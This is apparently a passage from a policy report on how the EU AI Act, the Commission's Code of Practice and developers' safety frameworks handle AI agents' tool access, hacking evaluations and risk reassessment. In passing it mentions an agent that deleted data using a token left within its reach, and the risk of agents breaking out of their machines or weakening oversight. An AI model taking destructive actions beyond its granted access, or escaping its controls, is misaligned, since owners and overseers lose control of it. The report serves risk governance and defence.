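The EU AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning that harm from the most capable models could affect the EU's market or society on a large scale. *Recital 110*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains this risk, lists a model's level of autonomy and "its access to tools" among the influences on it, along with factors such as misuse and how the developer releases the model. It also lists the effects of tool use as a separate concern, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duties by itself.

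Tools can also affect whether the EU AI Act classifies a model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that models above a set threshold belong in this category, and the European Commission can designate others after an overall assessment. The Commission's *Recital 111* page lists the tools a model can access among the criteria for that assessment. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

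The Act uses a different test for complete AI systems. A system counts as high-risk because of its field of use, such as employment or law enforcement, or because it is part of a regulated product. Ana's billing agent would probably fall outside these groups with or without a refund tool. The duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet. An amendment moved their start to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

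The most detailed provisions on tools are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can sign its safety and security chapter to help show that they comply with the Act. The chapter's list of risk sources puts the capability to use tools under one heading, access to tools and the level of human oversight under another, and a model's tendencies, such as a disregard for legal duties, under a third. This is close to the division between skill, reach and autonomy in an agent's profile. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the attention to all these sources as an advance on companies' existing practice.

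When developers test for dangerous capabilities, the Code requires them to bring out the model's full ability, for example by adapting its tools and harness. The tests have to meet at least two standards:

- They must match what relevant attackers could get out of the model.
- They must match the expected conditions of use, such as equivalent tools. Those conditions include integrations that the developer plans or is considering, and known integrations of similar models if the developer can't rule out a similar use.

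A developer would therefore break the Code if it tested a model in a chat window and then sold it as a coding agent with a shell, or if it tested the model with a shell but ignored a widely available toolkit that attackers could use. Developers must also describe in their reports how they brought out the model's abilities, and supply at least five random samples from each relevant test, so the EU's AI Office can check which tools the model had.

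The Code also covers changes after release, and gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that can oblige a developer to update its risk report. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. These duties apply only when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the change materially undermines its earlier case for accepting the risk, so the developer makes the first judgement.

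### The rules of three developers

Developers also have frameworks of their own, which set thresholds of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body, collects its members' thresholds for hacking ability as of January 2026:

| Developer | Threshold, in brief | Does it mention tools? |
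|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | No |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets | No |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A "tool-augmented model" finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or a model plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Yes, in the first alternative |

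The difference in wording matters less than it might appear, because a model can't automate an attack without tools. The Frontier Model Forum reports that in hacking exercises, testers typically give the model a harness and tools to find the most harm it could cause. The tools include a shell and pwntools, a library for writing exploits. Testing whether an agent can operate common security programs is also standard. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 this way, with a shell and standard security software.

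The thresholds don't specify which tools a tester should use. The Forum's report says that developers have no standard method for choosing them, which makes their results difficult to compare. Two companies could apply the same threshold to equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions if one supplied a plain shell and the other a toolkit like Incalmo. The Code's requirement to match real attackers is stricter as written, but it doesn't name a toolkit either.

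Developers also revise these frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, six months after the Forum's comparison, and includes regular risk reports and external review. The Forum's wording therefore reflects the rules as of January, and a company that relies on a threshold should check the current version.

### Assess the model or the system?

Testing a model once, with the best tools available, has practical advantages. A few developers build the leading models, while thousands of companies deploy them, and the developer has the staff and access to do the work. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate time for most tests of systemic risk. Repeating such a test for 5,000 companies that use the same model would take 100,000 business days. Testing before release also lets the developer hold the model back. Above all, attackers such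 as the espionage group GTG-1002 choose their own tools and won't submit their systems for review or fill in ARC's twelve scores.

However, a test of the model alone can't cover everything a deployment adds. Zheng and colleagues argue that a company should decide how much autonomy to allow by looking at the model, the harness and the organisation around them. Whether an action can be undone depends on the application, even if the model is the same. In their examples, a coding agent's changes to a shared code repository are reversible, but an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process are not.

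Some risks come from the people and procedures around an agent, so a better test of the model wouldn't reveal them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists policies that drift over time, reviewers who trust an agent's code too readily, gaps in monitoring, and oversight that gradually weakens. It argues that current risk management for advanced AI offers little help with these problems, and looks to industries such as aviation and nuclear power for methods.

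Assessing each system also has weaknesses. The company doing the assessment may have no security specialists and may strongly want the agent approved. It also can't measure abilities that its own tasks never call for, such as breaking out of the machine the agent runs on.

Whether to measure the model's highest score or the agent's actual access depends on who picks the tools. An attacker will use the best tools available, so the highest score is the relevant measure for misuse. For accidents, the relevant measure is the access that the owner has left within the agent's reach. No test of hacking ability would have predicted the PocketOS deletion, but a review of the machine might have found the token that the agent used. The Code takes some account of both. It applies to models, not systems, but it requires developers to consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into.

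Neither assessment stays valid when an agent gains tools after release. Much depends on who adds them:

| Who adds the tool | What should follow | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Under the Code, a new report if the change is material | The developer judges whether it is |
| The company using the agent | In ARC, a new set of scores | ARC is voluntary, and the person who connects the tool may not tell the reviewer |
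| The provider of an MCP server | The agent's host fetches the new list | MCP doesn't require anyone to reassess the agent |
| The agent itself | A review before the tool runs | The reviewer may not know that the tool exists |

A harness can close part of this gap by blocking any tool that wasn't on the list when the company assessed the agent. Someone then has to review each new tool together with the existing ones. Adding one tool to an agent with 20 creates 20 new pairs and 190 new groups of three, too many to test by hand. But the company could label each tool by whether it brings in text from outsiders, gives access to private data or can send data out, and have the harness block any set of tools that together has all three labels. This check wouldn't help with an unrestricted shell, which gets all three labels by itself, unless the company isolates the machine it runs on.
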